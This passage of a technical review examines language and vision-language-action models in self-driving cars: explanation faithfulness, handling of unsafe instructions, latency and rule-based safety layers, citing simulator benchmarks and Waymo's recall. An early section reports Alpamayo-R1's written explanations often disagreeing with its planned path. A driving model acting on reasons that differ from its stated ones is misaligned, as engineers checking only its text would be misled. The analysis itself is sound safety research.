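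Groups other than NVIDIA also combine the two methods. *Alpamayo-R1* cites Poutine, a reasoning VLA fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which won Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images.

### Does the explanation steer the car?

A passenger or engineer who reads the explanation will probably assume that it gives the real reason for the manoeuvre. After imitation training, Alpamayo-R1's explanation matched its path in only 62% of cases, although explanations that the checking program couldn't interpret also counted as mismatches. In one example, the explanation described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and never moved off.

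Rewarding only the reasoning raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered its agreement with the path to 53%. Better explanations therefore don't guarantee better driving, and a developer who checked only the text would have missed the growing mismatch. The separate reward for consistency raised agreement to 85%.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the explanation causes the action, because the model derives both from the same images. A stronger test is to change only the words and see whether the path changes. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA, *SimLingo*, on examples of this kind. It drives in CARLA with a front camera and learned by imitating a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's data. In ordinary recordings, the instruction matches what the driver did, so a model can often guess the right path from the image and ignore the words. Renz and colleagues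 therefore paired each scene with several instructions and computed a different path for each. In open loop, this raised the share of instructions that the model followed from under 30% to 73%.

SimLingo's own commentary made much less difference. By default, the model writes what it should do and why before it plans a path, but Renz and colleagues found that this step did not improve its driving by a statistically significant amount. They also trained a version without any language tasks and tested both on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. The version without language tasks succeeded on 64.7% of the routes, compared with 67.3% for the full model. Results varied by two to three percentage points between training runs, so that gap could be due to chance.

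*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the DriveBench benchmark that a model's plausible answers about a scene can come from cues in the question or from general knowledge, without reliable support from the image. An explanation can therefore sound right and match the path but describe the road incorrectly.

They also describe two attempts to tie reasoning to action. RDA-Driver adds a constraint meant to keep the model's reasoning consistent with its planned path. In CF-VLA, the model proposes meta-actions, reasons about their consequences in the scene, and revises them before acting. This resembles the counterfactual rollouts in XMind, which run in a simulator. CF-VLA relies on the model's own forecast instead, so it may be vulnerable to the misjudged motion that caused trouble in the Delft merges.

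Language can also serve as a memory. Alpamayo-R1's input covers only the last two seconds, so it no longer includes a warning sign the car passed half a minute ago. AD-Memo, from September 2026, is about using language as memory within a single drive, whereas DiLu's memory carries cases from one drive to the next.

### What the behaviour planner used to do

Older driving software divides the work between separate programs. One detects other road users, another chooses the route, and a rule-based behaviour planner decides whether the car can safely follow the next route instruction. If the route requires a move to the left lane and another car is there, the behaviour planner delays the move.

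A VLA has no such planner. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this design passes fewer errors from one program to the next and improves with more data. But the network has to learn from examples when to follow an instruction and when to delay it. Given the same instruction and similar images, a recorded driver may change lanes at once, wait, or stay in the same lane, and the network is trained only on the resulting path. Engineers also lose a written rule they could read, test and correct.

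To measure the downside of this, Xie and colleagues built two tests, one with safe instructions and one with unsafe ones, so that a model couldn't do well on both by always obeying or always ignoring instructions. The first has 210 CARLA routes with no other traffic and every light green, so the model should carry out every instruction. Each route starts with a target speed, followed by manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. The second uses 150 Bench2Drive routes and gives the instruction just as a hazard appears. For instance, the model is told to speed up to 15 m/s, which would be harmless on an open motorway, while a pedestrian is crossing.

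Their own model, SafeDriveVLA, is trained to make the behaviour planner's decision explicitly. Before planning a path, it outputs one of three modes:

- **Strict:** carry out the instruction now.
- **Cautious:** follow the instruction while yielding to hazards.
- **Fallback:** override the instruction because following it isn't safe.

A program labelled the training examples based on what the recorded driver did over the next 2.5 seconds. For example, when the instruction was to follow the road, a car above 6 m/s that held its speed and stayed in its lane counted as strict. A car that braked harder than 2.5 m/s² without moving sideways counted as fallback.

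The mode influences the path. In a scene with a vehicle blocking the road, Xie and colleagues forced the model to use each mode in turn and sampled 12 plans for each. The car hardly moved in the fallback plans but still headed forward in the plans for the other two modes. This is more direct evidence than agreement between text and path, though it comes from only a few example scenes.

SafeDriveVLA also receives a forecast of what would happen if it obeyed the instruction. A program identifies the requested manoeuvre and looks up the average path for it in the training data. A separate network, called a world model, then predicts how the scene would develop over 2.5 seconds if the car followed that path. The forecasts contain useful information about danger. Xie and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could rank scenes with a hazard two seconds ahead above scenes without one. On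 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.65 from the current images, 0.74 from the forecast and 0.79 from the images that actually followed.

The table's first three columns of results come from the test without traffic, and the last three come from the test with unsafe instructions. The published percentages are consistent with 62 lane changes, 33 to the left and 29 to the right.

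| | Lane changes completed | All manoeuvres completed | Error in speed | Success rate | Collisions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 of 62 | 52.4% | 1.44 m/s | 36.7% | 66 | 60 |
| SimLingo, prompted to follow instructions | 0 of 62 | 55.6% | 1.31 m/s | 12.7% | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, prompted for safety | 0 of 62 | 55.6% | 1.67 m/s | 38.0% | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or forecasts | 10 of 62 | 55.1% | 2.62 m/s | 45.3% | 46 | 47 |
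| SafeDriveVLA with modes only | 12 of 62 | 59.8% | 4.05 m/s | 70.5% | 40 | 10 |
| Full SafeDriveVLA | 42 of 62 | 83.0% | 4.28 m/s | 67.3% | 38 | 9 |

SimLingo completed none of the lane changes it was instructed to make in closed loop, although Xie and colleagues cite an open-loop success rate of 83% for the same manoeuvre. In closed loop, a model has to continue the manoeuvre for several seconds while the view changes, and it can steer back into its old lane at any point.

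The scoring somewhat exaggerates the failure, because once a model fails an instruction, all later instructions on that route count as failed too. In the example routes, the lane changes come after a turn or a merge. But SimLingo passed more than 80% of its turns, so earlier mistakes can't have caused all 62 failures.

Under unsafe instructions, collisions fell from 60 with the safest version of SimLingo to 38 with SafeDriveVLA. SafeDriveVLA without the modes or the forecasts had 46 collisions, so 14 of the 22 avoided collisions come from other differences between the two systems, such as the underlying model and the way it outputs a path. The remaining eight could easily be due to chance.

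The modes had a much clearer effect on traffic violations, which fell from 47 to 10, and on the success rate, which rose from 45.3% to 70.5%. They seem to have taught the model to follow traffic rules when an instruction conflicts with those rules. It is much less certain that the modes help the model avoid other road users.

The forecasts mainly helped the model carry out safe instructions, raising completed lane changes from 12 to 42. Xie and colleagues think the model with modes alone was too cautious because it couldn't predict the consequences of an instruction. The training data may also have contributed to this caution. In a sample of 3,225 training frames, only 102 had an instruction to change lanes, and the driver's mode was fallback in 78 of those.

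But the gain may have another cause. The program that selects the average path identifies the manoeuvre by matching words in the instruction, such as "turn left", so the forecast shows the model the requested manoeuvre even if the model misinterprets the sentence. The word matching worked because the instructions came from fixed lists of paraphrases, and it might fail on a passenger's own wording. Giving the model the average path without a forecast would help to separate the two explanations.

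Caution may also account for some of the safety gains. On empty roads the full model missed the instructed speed by 4.28 m/s on average, and Xie and colleagues attribute most of the increase in this error to the modes. They don't report speeds for the routes with unsafe instructions. On ordinary Bench2Drive routes the full model's efficiency score was slightly above SimLingo's, so it probably doesn't drive slowly in general.

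SafeDriveVLA succeeded on 151 of those 220 ordinary routes, or 68.64%. SimLingo averaged 67.27%, with a spread of 2.11 percentage points over three training runs, so the two are about equally good on that measure. SafeDriveVLA's driving score, which also reflects how much of each route it completed, was 88.16, against 85.07 for SimLingo, a difference larger than SimLingo's spread of 0.95. In a small additional test, deliberately harmful instructions lowered both models' driving scores, but they lowered SafeDriveVLA's less.

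All of SafeDriveVLA's results come from the CARLA simulator. Xie and colleagues also tested four other VLAs on 300 scenes recorded on real roads, after changing the route command in each scene to an unsafe turn. The four models scored 6 to 18 points lower, out of 100, than they did under the original commands. The researchers didn't test SafeDriveVLA on these scenes because it had trained only on simulated images from a single camera.

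### What public roads can tell us

Xie and colleagues report that Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has rolled out its VLA driver model to customers' cars, and that NVIDIA is bringing Alpamayo to production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. They don't say how much of the driving the models do or what other software checks their plans, so we can learn little from these launches about how a VLA handles conflicts. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention, but gives no distance or number of drives.

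Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes its language model's role in more detail in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The system it describes has two parts that interpret the surroundings. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for fast reactions. The other, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes in which the meaning matters more than the geometry. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around, even if the lanes are clear.

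A third part, the decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. Waymo trains large versions of these models, but they can't run in a car in real time, so it then trains smaller ones to imitate them. It also trains the driver with reinforcement learning in a simulator. A Waymo taxi therefore combines both kinds of planner compared in the earlier sections.

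The language model has a limited role in this design. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo calls the model's output "hints" and says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. A separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

Alpamayo-R1's 99 ms latency suggests that a small model need not be too slow to control a car directly. The evidence from merges supports the concern about spatial awareness more than the concern about latency, since Gemini 2.5 Pro collided while merging even when it received exact positions and speeds.

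Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, went further in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said Waymo had found that purely end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has far more driverless experience than most companies, so its judgement is worth taking seriously. But its August post includes no test results for such systems, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

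Waymo's safety record doesn't settle the question either. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver on three measures of severity, over more than 170 million miles up to December 2025. These figures are for the whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and the checking layer. To isolate the language model's contribution, Waymo would have to compare its driving with and without the hints, and its two posts contain no such comparison.

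Waymo's taxis also have a Gemini assistant for passengers, which is separate from the driving system. A passenger can use it to request a stop, but it doesn't otherwise control the car's movement or route (Leggett, 2026, *Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi*).

In June 2026 Waymo recalled the driving software of 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Waymo describes the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In April, Waymo's cars six times drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway.

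Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty, and the form doesn't mention a language model. The vision-language model may have missed the cones, given a warning that the rest of the system outweighed, or played no part. In 2023, Fu and colleagues used traffic cones as their example to argue that driving requires common sense, so one might expect a vision-language model to help in such scenes.

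If Waymo's checking layer was working as described, it also approved these paths. A path between two cones can be free of obstacles and physically easy to drive, so a collision check alone would approve it. Waymo's update makes the software better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June.

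## How can slow or wrong decisions be kept from causing a crash?

In 2023, DiLu took 5 to 10 seconds to make each decision, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 125 to 250 m. In the merge with a 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s, the car would hit the one ahead before the first decision arrived.

Newer general-purpose models are not much quicker. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds safety checks and a language model to existing driving software, reports response times for three models on the same 20 requests. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 4.4 s and Anthropic's Opus 5 took 4.7 s, both running on remote servers. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model running on a local graphics card, took a median of 8.9 s. In *ADRD* (2025), Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran DiLu on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and each decision took 12 to 14 s.

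Models built for driving answer faster. In *GUARDAD*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured response times of 1.36 s for DriveLM and 2.75 s for Dolphins, two models that work from camera images. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) reduced the response time to 32 ms by splitting the work between two networks.

### How much time is there?

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on the car ahead at a speed $\Delta v$ and can brake at no more than $a_{\max}$. To avoid contact, it has to start braking within

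$$t_{\max} = \text{TTC} - \frac{\Delta v}{2\,a_{\max}}$$

With a closing speed of 10 m/s and the dry-road limit of 7.06 m/s², the last term is 0.7 s. A time to collision (TTC) of 3 s leaves 2.3 s for sensing, deciding and applying the brakes. A TTC of 2 s, the danger threshold in the Virginia prompt, leaves 1.3 s, and a TTC of 1.5 s leaves 0.8 s. AutoAgent0's collision check covers the next 1.5 s for vehicles and 3 s for pedestrians, or longer if the car needs more time to stop.

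The last column below shows how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake in the merge if it did nothing until the decision arrived.

| Driver | Time per decision | Distance at 25 m/s | Braking needed in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu with GPT-3.5 | 5–10 s | 125–250 m | too late |
| DiLu with o3-mini | 12.4–14.3 s | 310–358 m | too late |
| GPT-6 Astra in AutoAgent0 | 4.4 s | 109 m | too late |
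| Dolphins | 2.75 s | 69 m | 20 m/s², beyond the limit |
| DriveLM | 1.36 s | 34 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.099 s | 2.5 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Two-network design by Li and colleagues | 0.032 s | 0.8 m | 1.7 m/s² |

These times come from different hardware, so small differences mean little. But a general-purpose model that takes more than four seconds to answer is too slow for this merge, however good its answer is.

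### Using the language model only before deployment

A car that never consults the language model on the road avoids the delay altogether. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TeLL-Drive*, had GPT-4o mini teach an RL planner at the start of its training. Anvar and colleagues used a language model to score an RL planner's actions, whereas this one shows the planner what to do. Training works like this:

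1. A program estimates how soon the ego vehicle and each nearby vehicle will come into conflict, and finds the most urgent case.
2. It retrieves similar situations from a memory that holds up to 20 cases.
3. GPT-4o mini receives the scene, the risks and the retrieved cases, reasons in writing, and picks one of five manoeuvres.
4. The RL planner adjusts its network to earn more reward, but has to stay close to the teacher's choices.
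5. After each drive, a program looks for risky moments. If the risk passed a threshold, GPT-4o mini analyses what went wrong and the system updates the memory.
6. After the first 10% of the training steps, the teacher drops out. The planner gradually gets more freedom and learns from the reward.

The fourth step is a constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{\pi^S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^S(s),\, \pi^T(s)\right) \le \sigma$$

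Here $\pi^S$ is the planner's policy and $\pi^T$ is the teacher's. The limit $\sigma$ on the difference between them starts small and grows during training. GPT-4o mini outputs only one action, so part of the planner's network learns to estimate the teacher's probabilities.

Xu and colleagues tested the result in highway-env. The table gives success rates, with mean speeds in parentheses.

| | Left turn at a junction | Merge | Motorway | Time per decision |
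|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 58% (8.8 m/s) | 83% (13.0 m/s) | 71% (22.0 m/s) | 2 ms |
| PPO with a memory of recent steps | 74% (5.3 m/s) | 30% (22.1 m/s) | 88% (20.3 m/s) | 3 ms |
| DiLu | 57% (7.3 m/s) | 46% (14.9 m/s) | 78% (23.4 m/s) | 3.9–6.2 s |
| TeLL-Drive | 88% (7.4 m/s) | 91% (16.5 m/s) | 100% (23.5 m/s) | 3–4 ms |

On each road, TeLL-Drive drove faster than the RL planner that came closest to matching it, so slow driving doesn't explain its lead. It also beat its GPT-4o mini teacher on all three roads, so it learned something from practice that the teacher couldn't supply.

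It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the teacher, because TeLL-Drive's network also has attention layers, which the other RL planners in the table lack. Xu and colleagues also trained the same kind of network without a teacher. With the teacher, it learned faster and ended with a higher reward at the junction and in the merge, but the final rewards on the motorway were similar. They report this comparison only as reward curves, and they don't say how many test drives they used to calculate the success rates.

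The trained planner also ran in a real car on a test site, with simulated traffic around it. The car gave way to an oncoming vehicle in one left turn, and in another it went first and the simulated vehicle stopped. This shows that the planner can run on a real car in real time, but two runs are too few to estimate how often it would crash.

Zeng and colleagues had a language model write the driving program. In their system, ADRD, o3-mini acts as planner, coder and summariser. The planner writes tactics in plain language, each with a condition and a priority. For example, if the car ahead is too close and the gap is shrinking fast, the tactic is to check the left lane, then the right, change lane if it is safe, and otherwise slow down. The coder turns the tactics into a Python function that returns one of highway-env's five meta-actions, and the simulator runs it. After a collision, the summariser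 uses the recent movements of all the vehicles to work out whether the tactic or the code was at fault. The planner or the coder then revises its work, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike DiLu's stored corrections, ADRD's next version has to drive, so a bad correction has a chance to show up as a new crash.

The table gives the average time driven safely, over 20 drives per setting.

| | 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 6 lanes, density 3.0 |
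|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for 90,000 steps | 10.9 s | 8.6 s | 5.5 s |
| DiLu with o3-mini | 23.0 s | 16.0 s | 10.1 s |
| ADRD | 25.2 s | 16.8 s | 13.6 s |

ADRD's lead over DiLu is small and, with 20 drives, may be due to chance. More usefully, the written rules did about as well as calling the same model at every step, while the time per decision fell from over 12 s to less than a microsecond. Neither method drove well in the densest traffic. The lowest target speed in this test was 20 m/s, so slowing down could not have prevented every crash.

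Engineers can read and edit such rules, but this gets harder as traffic gets denser. When Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive style, the decision tree was 10 levels deep at a traffic density of 0.75 and 34 levels deep at 1.25. Few people could check 34 nested conditions by eye, and the comparisons above all used traffic denser than 1.25.

Both designs also lose the main benefit of having a language model in the car, which is its ability to reason about unexpected scenes. If a truck loaded with traffic cones appears ahead, neither a trained network nor a fixed set of rules can work out what the cones mean. The designers have to anticipate that scene, or something like it, before the car leaves the factory.

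### Smaller models and parallel models

Another way to save time is distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one. The small Talking Vehicles model skips the large model's written reasoning and takes 0.14 to 0.45 s per decision, depending on the length of its message, instead of 10 s. Cui and colleagues found that it collided no more often than the large model in the scenarios set up for an accident. But it also tended to wait, as it had on a clear road, and this lowered its success rate somewhat. When it had to overtake a stopped truck with an oncoming car hidden from view, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 99% for the large model, and all its failures were time-outs.

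Li and colleagues kept the large language model but designed a system that doesn't wait for its decisions. They started from LMDrive, whose 7-billion-parameter language model reprocesses the whole drive so far at every decision. This takes 59 ms with 10 stored frames and 169 ms with 100. The simulator advances every 50 ms, so LMDrive decides at every second step and repeats its last command in between.

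In the new design, the language model saves its intermediate results in a cache and adds one frame every 0.2 s. At every step, a second network, with 337 million parameters, plans the path from the cache and the current camera image. The cache is always slightly out of date, so Li and colleagues trained this network with caches of varying age. They tested it on 32 short routes in CARLA.

| | LMDrive | New planner, every second step | New planner, every step |
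|---|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Infraction score (1 means no violations) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 3.2 | – | 11.2 |

With the new planner, the car got much further than with LMDrive but hit other vehicles more than three times as often per kilometre, or about once every 90 m. LMDrive often left its route or ran out of time, so it missed some of the traffic that the new planner had to deal with. Li and colleagues say that this explains only part of the increase and that their planner has not learned to get through that traffic safely.

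The middle column separates the effect of fresh decisions from the effect of the new network. Deciding at every step instead of every other step raised route completion by 12 points and cut red-light violations per kilometre by a third. The driving score hardly changed, though, because deciding more often doesn't make a car safe if its decisions in traffic are poor.

Other designs skip the reasoning when time is short, or speed it up. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a model that can produce a valid path at any moment and adds written reasoning only when there is time, which allows ten plans a second. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Dinh and Khan, 2026) uses a second, specialised reasoner for the routine parts of an explanation and keeps the full model for the unexpected ones. This made the reasoning step of NVIDIA's Alpamayo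 planner about four times as fast. If the same speed-up applied to Alpamayo-R1's 70 ms explanation, its whole cycle would take about 47 ms instead of 99 ms.

In *AutoMoT* (2026), planning quality barely changed when the part of the model that interprets the scene used images one second older than those used by the part that plans the path. This is encouraging for ordinary driving, but in the merge the gap shrinks by 10 m in one second, and a failure there could easily have little effect on an average over many scenes. CoLMDriver, in which a fast planner drives while the cars negotiate, also assumes that the slow model's answer will still be valid when it arrives.

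### Checking a decision before the car acts on it

A fast planner can still choose badly, so some designers add a safety layer that can reject or replace an action. A simple example is LIDSA's collision monitor, which slows one of two vehicles about to meet in the same patch of road.

*SARAD*, from May 2026, uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict whether a proposed action will lead to a collision within two seconds, given the traffic situation. If the predicted risk is too high, fixed rules replace the action with a safer one, such as emergency braking or staying in lane. The model was trained on 20,000 situations from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 safe ones. Because the crashes came from the highway-env simulator, the model may not recognise a danger that never caused a crash there.

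GuardAD, also from May 2026, checks the decisions of models that drive from camera images. Image-recognition software finds the other road users and turns the scene into simple true-or-false statements, such as "a cyclist is approaching in front". Rules then turn these into requirements, in this case to slow down or stop. To account for how a danger develops, GuardAD weighs the evidence from the last four steps:

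$$p(\hat{Z}_t) \propto \exp\left(\sum_k w_k f_k\right)$$

Here $\hat{Z}_t$ is a possible set of requirements for the present moment, $f_k$ is the number of times rule $k$ holds for that set and the recent history, and $w_k$ is the rule's weight. If one set has a weighted total of 3 and another has 2, the first is $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable. When the proposed action breaks a requirement, GuardAD has GPT-4o write that requirement into the prompt, and the driving model decides again.

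Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD in the CARLA simulator, in a scenario where a pedestrian suddenly runs into the road. An experienced driver, using the controls of a physical vehicle, hit the pedestrian in 7 of 20 trials (35%). The researchers then gave the recorded images to DriveLM, which failed in 13 of 20 trials (65%) without GuardAD and 8 of 20 (40%) with it.

The human driver actually drove, while the two models only responded to recordings. They passed a trial if they called for a stop at any point in the 2.5 s before the recorded collision, even just before impact, and needless stops were not penalized. The 40% is therefore not comparable with the driver's 35%. At 10 m/s on a dry road, a car has to start braking at least 0.7 s before impact. DriveLM with GuardAD took an average of 1.77 s to answer in a separate timing test, so even an answer based on the first image in the 2.5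 s window would come barely in time. In a closed-loop test in CARLA, GuardAD raised DriveLM's success rate from 8.5% to 12.3% of routes, so DriveLM still failed on most of them.

The most thorough test of a safety layer is *AutoAgent0*, from October 2026. An existing driving model proposes several paths, and a program gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = N \cdot D \cdot P \cdot \frac{5T + 5E + 2L}{12}$$

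$N$ is 0 if the path leads to a collision within the time the check covers, $D$ is lower if the path ends off the road, and $P$ is 0 if the path gives a pedestrian too little time. Each is 1 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the time to collision (TTC) is acceptable, $E$ measures progress from 0 to 1, and $L$ is 1 if the car ends up near the centre of a lane. The program accepts scores of at least 0.43. Stopping safely in lane scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. So does a path that makes full progress but fails the TTC check for another vehicle, as long as the program predicts no collision.

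If no path passes, Opus 5 uses the front camera images to choose one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or going round an obstacle. A program calculates the exact path and checks it with the same score. If the path fails, Opus 5 receives the reason and can try again, up to three calls in total. If no path passes after that, the car brakes.

Fail2Drive, the main benchmark for this system, has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair share the same roads, start and destination, but one contains a familiar kind of situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it, such as a wall with a picture of a road on it. The table shows the success rates of three driving models with and without AutoAgent0.

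| | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% → 69.0% | 27.6% → 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% → 85.7% | 52.7% → 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% → 95.3% | 75.0% → 85.3% |

SimLingo, the vision-language-action model described earlier, succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the unfamiliar ones.

Some of these gains come from better sensors. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, while AutoAgent0 adds lidar and its own detector, with extra training on pedestrians and obstacles. BridgeDrive already had lidar and supplied the base for that detector, so its gain of about 10 points on unfamiliar routes probably better reflects what the checks and recovery manoeuvres add. The extra detector training contributed to that gain too.

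### What stopping costs

A safety layer that only brakes can prevent a crash and still leave the car stuck in the road. On 34 of the Fail2Drive routes, *AutoAgent0* varied the score that a path needs to pass and found a direct trade-off between preventing crashes and keeping the car moving.

| Minimum score | Collisions per route | Routes that ran out of time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
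| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

With the strictest check, the car never hit anything, but it failed to finish 12 of the 34 routes in time. On a public road, such a car may be stopped in a lane, and drivers coming up behind it may have to swerve around it. The benchmark's results table includes the unfinished routes but not this effect on other drivers.

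On 160 of the routes, SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded 63.8% of the time, and adding any of three simpler safety layers lowered that rate. It fell to 55.6% with a layer that brakes when the distance to another vehicle becomes unsafe, 48.8% with one that adjusts speed along the planned path, and 46.3% with one that slows down when the driving model's output seems uncertain. AutoAgent0 reached 83.8%. In one example, the layer that adjusts speed braked in time, but the car then stayed stopped until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 got around the obstacle.

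The comparison puts the simpler layers at a disadvantage, though. Each could intervene only if its proposal scored higher than the original path, and the score rewards progress. In one scene, the distance-based layer proposed braking when animals crossed the road, but continuing scored higher, and the car hit the animals. In a normal installation, that layer's braking would have overridden the original path.

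Safety layers also depend on what they can detect. When AutoAgent0 received the true positions of all objects from the simulator, its success rate with SparseDriveV2 rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, so perception errors had lowered it by about seven percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn that GuardAD's rules can't correct for a road user that the image software misses. A safety layer also has to forecast what others will do, so even perfect detection would not be enough. AutoAgent0 assumes that other drivers will keep their steering and pedals as they are, which is wrong when a driver cuts in abruptly.

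### How much of the safety comes from the language model?

*SARAD* compares its language-model predictor with a conventional one that uses the same positions and speeds. Late in training, the average drive lasted 23.3 s with a plain deep Q-network, 24.4 s with the full system using the conventional predictor, and 24.9 s with the full system using the language model. The language model therefore added half a second to drives that could last up to 40 s, which could be luck because the learning curves show one training run per version. The simulator also supplies exact positions and speeds, so a few lines of arithmetic could predict most collisions up to two seconds ahead, but *SARAD* doesn't compare its predictor with such a calculation.

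Most of GuardAD's benefit comes from its rules. On a set of accident videos, GPT-4o judged whether DriveLM's answers would have led to an accident. The accident rate was 64.1% without GuardAD and 35.6% with it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that removes the forbidden actions and takes DriveLM's next choice without querying the model again. That version achieved about five-sixths of the reduction, with a rate of 40.3%. Forcing the car to stop or slow down after every violation gave the lowest rate, 28.7%, but the quality of the answers fell below that of DriveLM without any safeguard.

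*AutoAgent0* gives the clearest breakdown, because its authors added one component at a time to SparseDriveV2.

| | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| plus rule-based check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| plus better detection of the surroundings | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| plus recovery manoeuvres chosen by Opus 5 | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The rule-based check, which uses no language model, removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions on its own. Better detection roughly halved the rest. Lidar, radar and cameras do most of the detection, but a language model can help by judging whether a doubtful object is real. Letting Opus 5 choose recovery manoeuvres then almost tripled the number of collisions, because a car moving past an obstacle is more likely to hit something than one that stays put.

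Opus 5 helped the car make progress, raising the success rate by more than nine points. Its choice of manoeuvres mattered, since choosing at random gave a success rate of 73.0% and 0.210 collisions per route. The choice of model mattered less. GPT-6 Astra matched Opus 5's success rate with slightly fewer collisions (0.125 per route), and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B reached 80.5% with 0.210 collisions per route.

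This division of labour suits a slow model, because a program can stop the car within a fraction of a second and the language model can then take a few seconds to work out how to get past a building site. But *AutoAgent0* doesn't test this under real time pressure, because the simulator was paused during every recovery request, for a median of 4.2 s with Opus 5. A car still moving at 10 m/s would travel 42 m in that time. *AutoAgent0* concludes that a real car would need separate low-level safety control that keeps running during the wait.
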